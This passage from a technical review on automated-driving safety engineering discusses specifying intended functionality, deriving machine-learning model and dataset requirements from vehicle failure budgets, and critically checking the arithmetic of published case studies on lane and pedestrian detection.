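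The rules were logically consistent, so an automatic consistency check could not reveal the problem. Salem and colleagues found it by comparing the program's conclusion with the behaviour they expected. Because they had written down the assumption about the pedestrian's position, they could see what to change. They removed the condition on her exact location, a step that some German court decisions support. The car now stops for every pedestrian on the pavement close to a crossing, including people who are only waiting for a friend. The next refinement would have to include posture, which the perception system would then have to detect.

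Other researchers translate traffic law directly into formal logic. Salem and colleagues object that this hides the interpretation of the law inside the formulas, where nobody can challenge it. They make a similar criticism of *Scenario and Model Based Systems Engineering Procedure for the SOTIF Compliant Design*, which links a model of an automated car-park function to its safety argument and feeds the safety analysis results back into the specification. It links scenarios to requirements but, in their view, does not show which circumstance justifies which manoeuvre, so the wrong assumption about the pedestrian's position would have been hard to find.

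The demonstration covers only two scenarios and part of one country's traffic code, and the researchers entered every scenario by hand. They did not test whether the method scales to a whole city, and they left the link from behaviour to the required competencies for later work. Still, the example shows that even a single rule about crossings, with one pedestrian and one car, can contain a dangerous gap that remains after formal checking.

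### A fixed point above the network

Engineers can trace requirements back to a description of the intended functionality because it does not depend on how the system is built. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires the same independence of the safety requirements assigned to a learned component. In its example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The requirement does not mention a network or a performance measure, which engineers add in a later step.

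The requirement therefore remains valid when developers retrain or replace the network. The earlier test results no longer apply, but engineers can repeat the tests against the same requirement. If they had described the correct behaviour only through the old network's outputs or the old training set, they would have nothing stable to compare the new version with.

People who cannot interpret a neural network's weights can also check such a description. Salem and colleagues drew their rules as graphs, with arrows leading from signs and pedestrians to a manoeuvre, and found that the graphs helped legal experts understand the specification and contribute to it. A lawyer can object, for example, that "near the crossing" is too narrow.

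*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) adds that without a specification it is difficult or impossible to judge whether a system works as intended. If the specification is imprecise, developers may satisfy one interpretation while the regulator later adopts another. Formal specifications would avoid this, but they take much effort, and as of 2023 neither industry nor regulators had widely adopted them.

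However, the description is not fully independent of the implementation. The ODD includes the capability of the car's sensors, so a new camera can change it. Salem and colleagues therefore base their specification on the "target operational domain", the conditions in which people expect the vehicle to operate, whatever its design. But the choice of conditions to list still depends on the technology. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) note in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that metal structures may matter for a car with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant unless the car has a sensor for it. When the sensors change, the car must still stop for pedestrians, but developers have to review the list of conditions that could prevent it from stopping.

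### When "intended" means "specified"

A description of the intended functionality is a useful basis for tracing requirements only if it captures what is actually intended, and the vocabulary of ISO 21448 makes this hard to discuss. The standard defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality". *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes a "semantic gap" between the intended and the specified functionality, but under ISO's definition the two are the same, so this gap could never exist.

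Poddey and colleagues at Bosch avoid the contradiction by using two words. They follow ISO in using "intended" for what someone has stated explicitly, and they use "aimed" for what was actually meant. In the hidden-pedestrian case, the developers aimed for a car that does not hit people. The specification left out hidden areas, so driving past parked vans at 50 km/h was intended behaviour in ISO's sense, although it was not what the developers aimed for. Poddey and colleagues call the difference between the effect of a specification and the aim behind it the "specification gap". They reserve "semantic gap" for what is lost when people turn one verbal description into another.

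*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term "semantic gap" in a third way, for the difference between implied and realised functionality. This definition includes failures of the finished system as well as omissions in its specification. Readers therefore need to check which two things a writer is comparing.

ISO's definition is practical because testers can compare a car's behaviour with a document but not with an unspoken aim. A specification can still be wrong under this definition. ISO 21448 also covers insufficiencies of specification, which it judges by whether they lead to unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". If a gap between the specification and the unspoken aim makes a car unreasonably dangerous, the standard therefore covers it as an insufficiency of specification.

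A car that stops for everyone on the pavement near a crossing may be acceptably safe and still not be what its developers or passengers wanted. ISO notes that specified behaviour can differ from a driver's expectations without causing unreasonable risk, and such differences fall outside the narrow definition. That definition is defensible for a safety standard, but a team that uses it for the whole description needs another term for what people want.

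Rueß and Burton trace the semantic gap to three causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the surroundings, the same properties in the system, and the transfer to the system of decisions that used to rely on human intuition or ethical judgement. The crossing example illustrates the third cause, because human drivers recognise a pedestrian's intention without a definition of it, so nobody had to write one until the task was automated.

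Developers usually close known gaps by adding functions or operating modes. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* warns that this makes the system more complex without solving the general problem, since rare situations keep appearing. A description of the intended functionality could grow in the same way, as developers add hidden areas, then posture, then people on scooters. Each addition is justified, but no number of additions can prove that the description is complete.

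### Three overlapping circles

Poddey and colleagues use a diagram of three overlapping circles to show how aims, expectations and reality can differ. One circle contains the valid solutions, meaning those without unacceptable losses. Another contains what the developers expect, including their specifications and mental models. The third contains what the system actually does. The same four researchers and a fifth also wrote Stellet, Brade and colleagues (2019), *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem*, which ISO lists in the bibliography of ISO 21448.

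Strictly speaking, each point in the diagram is a combination of a purpose, a context and a technical realisation. It is simpler to think of the points as behaviours, and the circles then correspond roughly to intended behaviour in the everyday sense, specified behaviour and implemented behaviour. The pedestrian and stop-sign examples fit into four of the regions:

| Region | Example | How engineers can discover it |
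|---|---|---|
| Valid, expected and real | The car stops at a crossing, as specified | Tests confirm it |
| Expected and real, but not valid | The car passes parked vans at 50 km/h, as specified | Validation can find it, because the car does what the developers' model predicts |
| Real, but neither expected nor valid | The detector misses a pedestrian against a low sun and the car drives on | Monitoring of assumptions, or an accident |
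| Valid and real, but not expected | The network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that requires a stop | Monitoring of assumptions, since ordinary tests may seem to confirm the wrong expectation |

When the car stops at the unfamiliar stop sign, the test passes and the developers conclude that the network can read the sign. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it worse than missing evidence. It can arise whenever developers design a car and its tests from the same model of the world. If they assume that people cross the road only at crossings, they may put test pedestrians only at crossings, and every test will support the assumption.

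The proposed remedy is to write down each assumption and monitor it separately, before and after the car goes on sale. For example, the car or its operators could count how often people cross the road outside the assumed places. In the diagram, these monitors form a ring around the circle of expected behaviour. A wider ring means that the monitors catch more surprises before they cause harm.

Poddey and colleagues also explain that if one stage of development leaves out something relevant, later stages that build only on its results cannot restore it. In the hidden-pedestrian case, adding more pictures of visible pedestrians would not help, because the world model cannot represent a hidden area. Developers have to return to the level of the description where the omission occurred, and links between the levels help them find it.

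Nobody can draw the circles for a real car. The edge of the valid region depends on which risks society tolerates, and that tolerance changes. Poddey and colleagues accept that developers have no direct access to either the valid region or the system's real characteristics. Engineers can use the diagram to classify a problem they have found, but not to work out how many remain.

### How to specify a pedestrian

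Even a good description of the vehicle's behaviour contains words such as "pedestrian", which nobody can define completely. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki suggest first asking whether the requirement needs the word at all. They consider it impossible to specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" completely, but possible to specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which engineers could implement with suitable sensors and ordinary code. The obstacle requirement is stricter and also covers pedestrians. It is enough if the car only has to avoid obstacles, but not if it has to predict that one may start walking.

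Where the word is unavoidable, they recommend the strongest possible *partial* specification, together with requirements on the data. A partial specification is a constraint that every input and output must satisfy, even though it does not determine the output in every case. Let F(I) be a network's answer, yes or no, to the question whether image I contains a pedestrian. Three kinds of constraint are then:

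- Sufficient condition: if I meets the condition, then F(I) = yes. For example, an object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and standing upright, is a pedestrian.
- Necessary condition: if F(I) = yes, then I meets the condition. For example, a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall.
- Invariant: F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I, where g is a change that should not matter, such as shifting the picture by one pixel or adding snow.

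A wheelchair user does not meet the sufficient condition but is still a pedestrian, so the condition cannot serve as a definition. The necessary condition has exceptions too, such as a child on her father's shoulders, and Salay and Czarnecki claim only that it holds with high likelihood. A car that relies on a faulty sufficient condition may brake for something that is not a person, while one that uses a faulty necessary condition to reject detections may ignore a person.

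Invariants are useful because testers can check them without knowing the right answer for an image. But they are not enough by themselves, because a network that always answers "no" satisfies every invariant and every necessary condition. Testers would need the sufficient condition or labelled examples to detect such a network.

Salay and Czarnecki also list constraints from context, for example that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road and that a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. Statistical constraints apply to whole collections of images. For example, if the heights of the pedestrians in a dataset differ greatly from those in the population, the dataset is probably flawed, even if no single image is wrong.

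The main difficulty is what they call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines a pedestrian by heads, arms and legs, but an image consists of pixels, and nobody can completely specify what a leg looks like either. They suggest using a language closer to images, such as a jointed wire-frame figure that software can fit to a picture. Developers still have to train such a model partly from examples, so the problem remains for the smaller parts.

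Developers can still use partial specifications to find rare cases for a dataset, guide training, test the finished network and check its outputs while the car is driving. These specifications make it possible to recognise some errors without a label for every image.

### Using human sight as the standard

An invariant such as "snow should not matter" needs a limit, because enough snow hides everything. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes basing that limit on human vision. The researchers altered images, for example by adding artificial frost, and asked people to recognise the objects in them. They measured the visible change in each image on a common scale and estimated how much change people tolerate before their recognition suffers. The machine's performance should not suffer for changes within that range either.

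The method produces two kinds of requirement. The first kind is about accuracy; in one example, recognition accuracy should not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84. The second kind is about whether the network gives the same answers as before, right or wrong, so testers can check it on unlabeled images. In one example, the share of predicted labels that stay the same after frost is added should not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.91. Both limits come from measurements rather than a developer's guess, and a computer can check them automatically.

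These requirements compare a network with its own performance on unaltered images. A detector that finds only 40% of pedestrians in clear pictures and the same 40% in frosty ones could satisfy both. Developers also need a requirement on the detector's performance in good conditions. Hawkins and colleagues set such a requirement for cancer screening by considering human experts' error rates.

Human image recognition is also a different standard from human driving, because a person looking at a still picture does not have to steer, and a driver who recognises a pedestrian may still react too late. Matching people at recognising still pictures would therefore not show that a car causes less risk than human drivers, which was the need in the hidden-pedestrian case.

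The method also sets no requirement for conditions in which people cannot see. If glare from a low sun hides a pedestrian from the participants, that glare falls outside the tolerated range, so a network that misses her still complies. A sensible driver slows down when dazzled, and the description has to require the same of the car or require another sensor, such as radar, to detect the pedestrian.

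## From a vehicle requirement to a requirement on the model

A description of the intended functionality may require a car to stay in its lane on a motorway. The people who train its lane detector need a target they can check on labelled images, such as a minimum recall. To derive that target from the vehicle requirement, engineers have to decide how often the car may fail, what share of those failures the detector may cause, and how many wrong frames the rest of the car can compensate for. According to *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, researchers rarely discuss this step in a way that justifies the link to the safety of the whole system.

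*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives model requirements from vehicle requirements for a lane-centring function and gives a reason for every link. Readers can therefore check the numbers, and several numbers do not follow from the higher-level requirements.

### From 10⁻⁸ failures per hour to an accuracy of 0.889

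The car in the case study is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. A network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The top requirement is that the car stays within a safe area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. Two requirements on perception follow from it:

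- The estimated sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- When the detector finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.

The case study later treats 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. A car in the middle of its lane has 0.95 metres of room on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres.

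Shahbeigi and colleagues divide up the 10⁻⁸ using data from *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023), which sorts 2,629 disengagements of Californian test cars by cause. Perception accounts for 1,229 of these (47%), and lane detection alone for 157 (6%). Multiplying 10⁻⁸ by these shares gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ for perception and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the lane detector. Shahbeigi and colleagues do not show this calculation, but both results match the figures they use.

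If that is how they did it, the split has a weak basis, because it reflects which parts of those test cars caused the most disengagements, not how reliable each part can become. In the data from Richter and colleagues, lane detection caused 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ disengagements per hour, almost 800,000 times the rate the new budget allows. Disengagements are also not always dangerous failures, since a safety driver initiated all 157 and may often have done so as a precaution.

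The next step is to write requirements for the lane detector itself. In an example from Shahbeigi and colleagues, a conventional template only requires the detector to send the tracker the positions it has found for any visible markings. A detector that is wrong half the time could satisfy this. They therefore use a template with more slots:

| Slot | Meaning | Possible entry for the lane detector |
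|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | Motorway in sunshine |
| Condition | When it applies | Markings are visible |
| Metric | What testers measure | Sideways error |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | The permitted value | At most 0.66 metres |
| Input number | The frames over which testers judge it | 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How often the detector may violate it | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
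| Confidence | How certain the requirement itself is | Left to later work |

Four requirements on the detector use this template, covering the sideways error, false markings, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection. Each has a written justification. For example, the requirement on false markings uses a threshold of 30 centimetres to exclude debris and fragments of worn paint. Shahbeigi and colleagues give this as the minimum length of a standard broken lane marking, and they expect to adjust the threshold after testing.

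Developers cannot train a network directly against a failure rate per hour, so the last step turns these four requirements into ordinary scores. Accuracy here is the share of all results that are correct, including correct reports that there is no marking.

| Score | Required value | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 0.889 | A model of how errors build up over 143 frames, relaxed in view of other safeguards and validation results |
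| Recall | Above 0.910 | The limits on wrong frames and on frames without a detection |
| Precision | Above 0.995 | The same two limits |
| Mean squared error of correct detections | Below 0.66 m | The 0.66-metre limit on the sideways error |

### Checking the arithmetic

The limit on frames without a detection is 0.798, meaning that at most 79.8% of frames may be empty. This figure is the 94th root of the budget:

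(6 × 10⁻¹⁰)^(1/94) ≈ 0.798

The formula holds if the chance that a frame is empty does not depend on whether the previous frame was empty, but on real roads it does. At 31 m/s, a car covers 29 metres in 94 frames, so a 29-metre stretch without paint produces 94 empty frames in a row even if the detector is perfect.

The formula also treats a budget for an hour of driving as the probability that one particular run of 94 frames is empty. An hour contains 360,000 frames, and such a run can begin at almost any of them. If 79.8% of frames were empty at random, a run of 94 would occur about 0.00004 times per hour, more than 70,000 times the budget. This error is less serious than the independence assumption, because correcting it lowers the limit only to about 0.71. The change is small because taking a 94th root shrinks even very large differences.

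For wrong frames, Shahbeigi and colleagues do allow for errors that persist. They assume an initial error rate P that grows by 5% from frame to frame, require the "cumulative failure probability" over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and obtain P < 0.027. They do not print the formula, but this reconstruction gives the same result:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so P ≈ 0.027

Each factor should be the probability that one frame is wrong, so it cannot exceed 1. But the factors pass 1 after about 74 frames and end above 27. Capping them at 1 in the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.24. If the reconstruction is right, the published limit is therefore stricter than the growth model justifies. Shahbeigi and colleagues also offer no evidence for the 5% growth rate, and a different rate would change the limit.

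An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. The actual requirement is 0.889, which allows an error rate of 0.111, about four times as high. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the stricter figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but they give no calculation that leads from these to 0.889. The mention of validation results suggests that the network's achievable performance influenced the threshold, in which case the requirement was partly derived from the model.

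For recall and precision, they return to the stricter limit of 0.027. Together with the limit on empty frames, it still permits a recall as low as 0.882 and a precision as low as 0.866, so the published 0.910 and 0.995 must rest on further assumptions. These two thresholds also make the accuracy requirement redundant. A detector that only just meets both has an accuracy of at least

1 / (1/0.910 + 1/0.995 − 1) ≈ 0.906

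which is already above 0.889. Nor do they guarantee the limit of 0.027. On a motorway where every frame shows a marking, such a detector would be wrong in about 9% of cases, more than three times the limit.

The last requirement has the wrong unit. A mean squared error is an average of squared distances, so "0.66 m" has to mean 0.66 m². That limit allows a typical error of 0.81 metres, its square root, which is more than the 0.66 metres the requirement is meant to enforce. Keeping the typical error to 0.66 metres would require limiting the mean squared error to 0.44 m².

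Even with the right unit, an average cannot replace a limit on consecutive frames. Suppose that, in a test of 10,000 frames, the detector is off by 2 metres in 200 consecutive frames and by 10 centimetres in all the others. The mean squared error is only 0.09 m², so the detector passes easily, even though it violates the 143-frame limit that the score is meant to enforce.

An assessor can trace all these numbers, from the accuracy of 0.889 up to the 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, through documented links with a reason at every step. The links record where each number came from, but a number is valid only if a detector that meets the lower requirement also meets the one above it. The calculations here do not establish that.

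In fairness, this is a short case study, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work. Their documentation also makes the mistakes easy to find. If they had published the four thresholds without the links, readers would have had little to object to except the unit.

### Choosing what to measure

Several of these problems arise because the score does not measure what matters for the car. AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues that the lane-centring case builds on, addresses the choice of what to measure in the second of its six stages. The first stage determines which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, taking account of other components or people that could catch its errors. The second turns those safety requirements into requirements on the model, and the remaining four cover data, training, verification and deployment.

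For the pedestrian crossing mentioned earlier, AMLAS translates the requirement to identify people in their correct position into a requirement that no bounding box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. More specific requirements follow, such as locating a given feature to within 5 pixels and detecting whether anyone is in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Others concern robustness. For example, the detector must work across the full range of expected lighting and for any pose the person is in.

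AMLAS limits these requirements to outputs that matter for safety, and warns that errors that seem equivalent can have different effects. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph. Developers also have to record any assumptions they discover along the way. If the model can behave dangerously in a way nobody foresaw at the vehicle level, they report this to the people responsible for the system's hazard analysis, who may then have to change the higher-level requirements.

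The guidance suggests validating the finished requirements either by having domain experts review them or by simulating a system that meets them. Simulation would suit the lane-centring case well. Engineers could simulate a detector that has exactly the permitted recall and precision but makes its errors in long runs, and see whether the car stays in its lane. They could do this before training a network.

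AMLAS does not explain how to arrive at a figure such as 0.93. Shahbeigi and colleagues object that AMLAS acknowledges the need for specific requirements but does not show how to write them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, similarly says that the details of both AMLAS and ISO 21448 "must be chiseled out for each specific case".

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) shows that the choice of measure matters, because a box with a higher overlap score is not always safer. Under the usual overlap rule, a box that covers only 60% of a pedestrian and nothing else scores 0.6 and counts as correct. But a car whose planner treats everything outside the box as free space may hit the uncovered part. A far larger box that contains the whole pedestrian gets a low score,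 but a car that stays out of it cannot hit the pedestrian.

Cheng and colleagues therefore start from the goal of avoiding a collision and define a detection as safe if the predicted box completely contains the labelled one. They add a step that enlarges every predicted box while the car is driving, without retraining the network. To set the enlargement factors, they measure how much each box predicted on the training data would have to grow to contain its label and take the largest values, which in their example are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

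The enlargement would make even a perfect box 2.28 times its original area, lowering its conventional score from 1 to 0.44, so a test would count the pedestrian as missed. It would also violate the AMLAS example, which allows only 10% of extra size. Both requirements trace back to pedestrian safety, but they conflict because they are based on different assumptions about the rest of the car. Cheng and colleagues assume a planner with no safety margin of its own. If the planner already kept a metre away from every box, the larger boxes might only make the car brake or swerve for people on the pavement.

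Cheng and colleagues also tested their argument with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. They began with two premises:

1. The training data represent the ODD faithfully.
2. On the training data, the enlarged boxes always contain the labelled boxes.

The program could not at first derive the conclusion that the enlarged boxes always contain the pedestrian in the ODD. Nobody had stated that the labelled boxes contain the actual pedestrians, and the argument would fail if an annotator drew a box that left out an arm. The proof also needed the rule that if A contains B and B contains C, then A contains C. With both statements added, the proof succeeded.

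This exposed an easily missed gap that undermines attempts to calculate confidence in such arguments. If engineers were certain of both original premises, a common rule for combining evidence could make them certain of the conclusion too, even though it does not follow from the premises. But the proof depends on the first premise, that whatever holds for the training data holds throughout the ODD. Cheng and colleagues call this premise "extremely strong", and accepting it amounts to assuming that most functional insufficiencies do not exist. The enlargement also does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, because there is no box to enlarge.

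### Choosing how many errors to allow

Once engineers have chosen a measure, they need a limit that follows from the risk to the vehicle. *Self-Driving Car Safety Quantification via Component-Level Analysis* does this for a simple braking example by combining separate statistics on the perception system and the ODD. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, turn the idea into a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For each dangerous situation, the template bounds the probability of a crash by a product of three probabilities:

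P(crash) ≤ P(situation) × P(error pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

Only the second factor depends directly on the detector, so most of the argument stays the same when developers retrain the detector. In the worked example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. Salay and colleagues find by simulation and calculation that a 0.48-second gap in braking, or five frames at ten frames per second, can be enough for a collision. The tracker bridges nine missed frames, so the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 14 of the 55 frames in the approach to cause this gap.

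They then test a lidar detector on frames with a car ahead, separately for crowded and ordinary scenes. To allow for chance, they add a margin to the measured miss rate. The margin is larger where there are fewer test frames. From the resulting upper limit they calculate the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames:

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Probability of 14 or more misses |
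|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Weighted by how common each type of scene is, the probability is about 0.0001 per approach. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of it because the test set contained only 67 crowded frames, even though the detector performed slightly better in them. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the total would fall to about a ninth. A developer would therefore gain more from extra test data than from further training.

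Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres and that every dangerous pattern ends in a crash. Their final bound is a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames per hour, that is 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in about 126 hours. Engineers have to make this conversion before comparing the bound with an hourly target such as 10⁻⁸, because the per-frame figure looks misleadingly reassuring. The bound is deliberately pessimistic and comes from a research detector used to illustrate the method, so it doesn't predict how often a real car would crash.

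*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses an even simpler product, multiplying the rate of dangerous perception errors by the share of time in which such an error could cause a collision. In recordings from German motorways, this share is about 20%, so a car that averages a million hours between accidents could make at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous perception errors per hour. For comparison, human drivers there cause one accident with severe or fatal injuries in about 130,000 hours.

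For comparison, Oboril and colleagues tested a lidar detector with a recall of about 90% on 1.4 hours of recordings. The detector had a dangerous miss in 17 frames, or 12.1 per hour (they print "per second", but their further results fit only the hourly rate). The model converts this into one severe collision every 0.4 hours, which is more than two million times the permitted rate despite the detector's respectable recall. They stress that a production car would combine several sensors and do much better, and they assumed the worst case of a stationary vehicle ahead.

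A less demanding safety target leads to a more manageable requirement on the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The pilots are expected to see the sign themselves, so a failed warning counts as minor. Pai divides the permitted risk among the parts of the system and requires the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

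The detector examines 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if seven or more are misses. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are misses. The target allows p up to 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. At that value, the formula gives a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target permits. The model must therefore find the sign in at least 90% of images, which is a requirement any developer can understand.

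Pai's derivation is the clearest of these examples, and its arithmetic is correct. It leaves out false alarms, as Pai acknowledges, and it relies on the same independence assumption as the lane-centring case.

### Errors that come in runs

Once training ends, a network always gives the same answer to the same image. Successive frames from a moving car are almost identical, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss her in the next. Pai accepts that the 12 images of a sign are not independent, but he considers the requirements still valid because the formula only sets them, and testers must later check them on real image sequences without assuming independence.

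That defence works only if testers check the right requirement. Suppose a detector finds 90% of signs in every image they appear in and never finds the other 10%, perhaps because they are an older design. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but it overlooks one sign in ten instead of one in 5,000. Pai's list also includes the original requirement on whole taxi operations, which this detector would fail. Detecting 90% per image is therefore a useful target for developers, but it cannot replace the requirement Pai derived it from.

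Salay and colleagues see the same problem with unusual vehicles. If the detector misses one once, it will probably miss it throughout the approach. If this applies to one stationary vehicle in 1,000, the miss rate per frame rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which would hardly show up in a test. But the probability of a dangerous approach rises to at least 0.001, ten times the bound they calculated.

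Their template can accommodate this because it allows a different formula for each condition. They suggest that errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, whereas errors caused by the reflective surface of a particular car are not. Engineers would have to know which conditions cause lasting errors, but nobody will have identified all of them.

It also matters whether engineers count each frame or each miss as an error. Like recall, the error rate that Oboril and colleagues use doesn't show how long each miss lasts, as they acknowledge. The 17 dangerous frames in their test came from three misses. Counting three errors instead of 17 would have changed the model's prediction from a collision every 0.4 hours to one every 2.3 hours.

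Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some failures are certain to persist until someone removes their cause. They conclude that probabilities don't help with these failures, and that any reproducible failure in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and requires engineers to repeat the safety process. This rule makes sense if it refers to failures that recur under a condition engineers can describe, such as a low sun. It is impossible to follow if it covers every wrong frame, because testers can reproduce any mistake of a fixed network by showing it the same image again, and an accuracy requirement of 0.889 permits thousands of such mistakes in a large test set.

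### Whether testing can show such low rates

If failures occur at random, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a permitted failure rate takes about three divided by that rate in hours of failure-free testing. For 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, that is 300 million hours, or 34,000 years for a single car. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years. Showing that the lane detector meets its budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour would take 5 billion hours. A change to the network during that time could invalidate the results already collected.

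Road testing alone therefore cannot establish such rates before a car goes on sale. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) argues that engineers need a basis for confidence before they can observe extensive safe driving, and that this basis should come from an approach that they can verify mathematically or that requires less new data.

Testers can check the requirement derived for the model, an accuracy of 0.889, with a few thousand images. But the low rate for the vehicle then depends on the formula that connects the two numbers, which nobody has tested. If frame errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.111, the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row would be about 10⁻¹³⁷. That figure is not credible, because a single stretch of confusing road markings could produce such a run. The calculation fails because it assumes independence,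 and testing more images of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

Testers can avoid part of this assumption by testing whole encounters instead of single frames, because it then doesn't matter how the misses within one approach depend on each other. To show that at most one approach in 10,000 contains 14 or more misses, they need about 30,000 recorded approaches without such a case. For Pai's target of one in 5,000, about 15,000 approaches to a sign would be enough, and both numbers are large but realistic.

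The approaches still have to be independent and representative. Thirty thousand recordings of the same ten parked cars would provide little evidence, and recordings made only at midday would provide none about performance in low sun. If a car makes 80 such approaches an hour, as in the example by Salay and colleagues, one dangerous approach in 10,000 is still far from 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour. Engineers have to make up the difference with other sensors, a lower speed or a narrower ODD, and they need separate evidence for each.

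## From model requirements to dataset requirements

Pai's requirement that a detector find a no-entry sign in at least 90% of images means little unless it specifies which images. A detector could reach 90% on pictures taken at midday and miss most signs on a wet evening. The lane-centring thresholds, such as a recall above 0.910, have the same problem. Dataset requirements address it by specifying what the training and test data must contain and how people must label them.

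Labels also determine what the network learns to classify as a pedestrian. If annotators label wheelchair users as bicycles in both the training and the test set, the test counts the network's mistake as correct, and no score will reveal it. Someone therefore has to specify what correct data is, independently of the images.

In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) ask for such a description as part of the safety requirements on perception. For pedestrians, it covers pose, size and movement, and anything in the ODD that affects how well a system can see them, such as light, occlusion, clothing and crowding.

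The list of classes also needs a justification. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) takes candidate classes first from a legal text and then from popular datasets, and groups them by how the automated vehicle must behave towards them. Cars and taxis can both be on the list if their legal and safety requirements are identical. The required behaviour could be deduced from the law, but sorting the classes by safety required human experts.

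### The dataset lifecycle and its nine properties

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a dataset has its own requirements, design and tests, much like safety-related software. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe the lifecycle in six phases. For the low-sun crossing, they might look like this:

1. Requirements: engineers derive from the safety requirements and the ODD that the data must include pedestrians against a low sun.
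2. Design: they decide how many images to record on the road, how many to simulate, and which details to store with each, such as the height of the sun.
3. Implementation: drivers record the images, and annotators label them.
4. Verification: testers check whether the dataset meets its stated requirements.
5. Validation: they check whether it serves its purpose.
6. Maintenance: the team watches for changes on the road and updates the data.

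A dataset can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the requirement specifies 500 low-sun images and the dataset has 500. The dataset passes verification, but if all the images show only adults and the car will drive past schools, it should fail validation. Engineers then have to correct the requirement as well as the data.

Engineers carry out safety analyses during the first three phases. In a hazard and operability study, for example, they apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned data. Combining "no" with "pedestrians at night" identifies a possible gap in the data.

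Engineers also derive requirements from nine safety properties. In the table, the violations of completeness and independence come from Abbaspour and colleagues, and the others are invented:

| Property | Meaning | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The labels have a known and acceptable error | Boxes often cut off pedestrians' legs, and nobody has measured how often |
| Completeness | The data cover the input space and the critical scenarios | There are no night images, although the car drives at night |
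| Correctness | The data match the real phenomenon | A simulator draws a low sun without glare |
| Independence | No information leaks between training and test data | Successive video frames end up in both sets |
| Integrity | Storage and processing have not damaged the data | Compression erases distant pedestrians |
| Representativeness | The distribution fits the ODD | A fifth of the driving is in rain, but only 1% of the images |
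| Temporality | The data are still up to date | The images are older than electric scooters |
| Traceability | People can reconstruct how a team used the data | Nobody knows which version trained the released network |
| Verifiability | Someone can check the data objectively | A requirement asks for "enough variety" |

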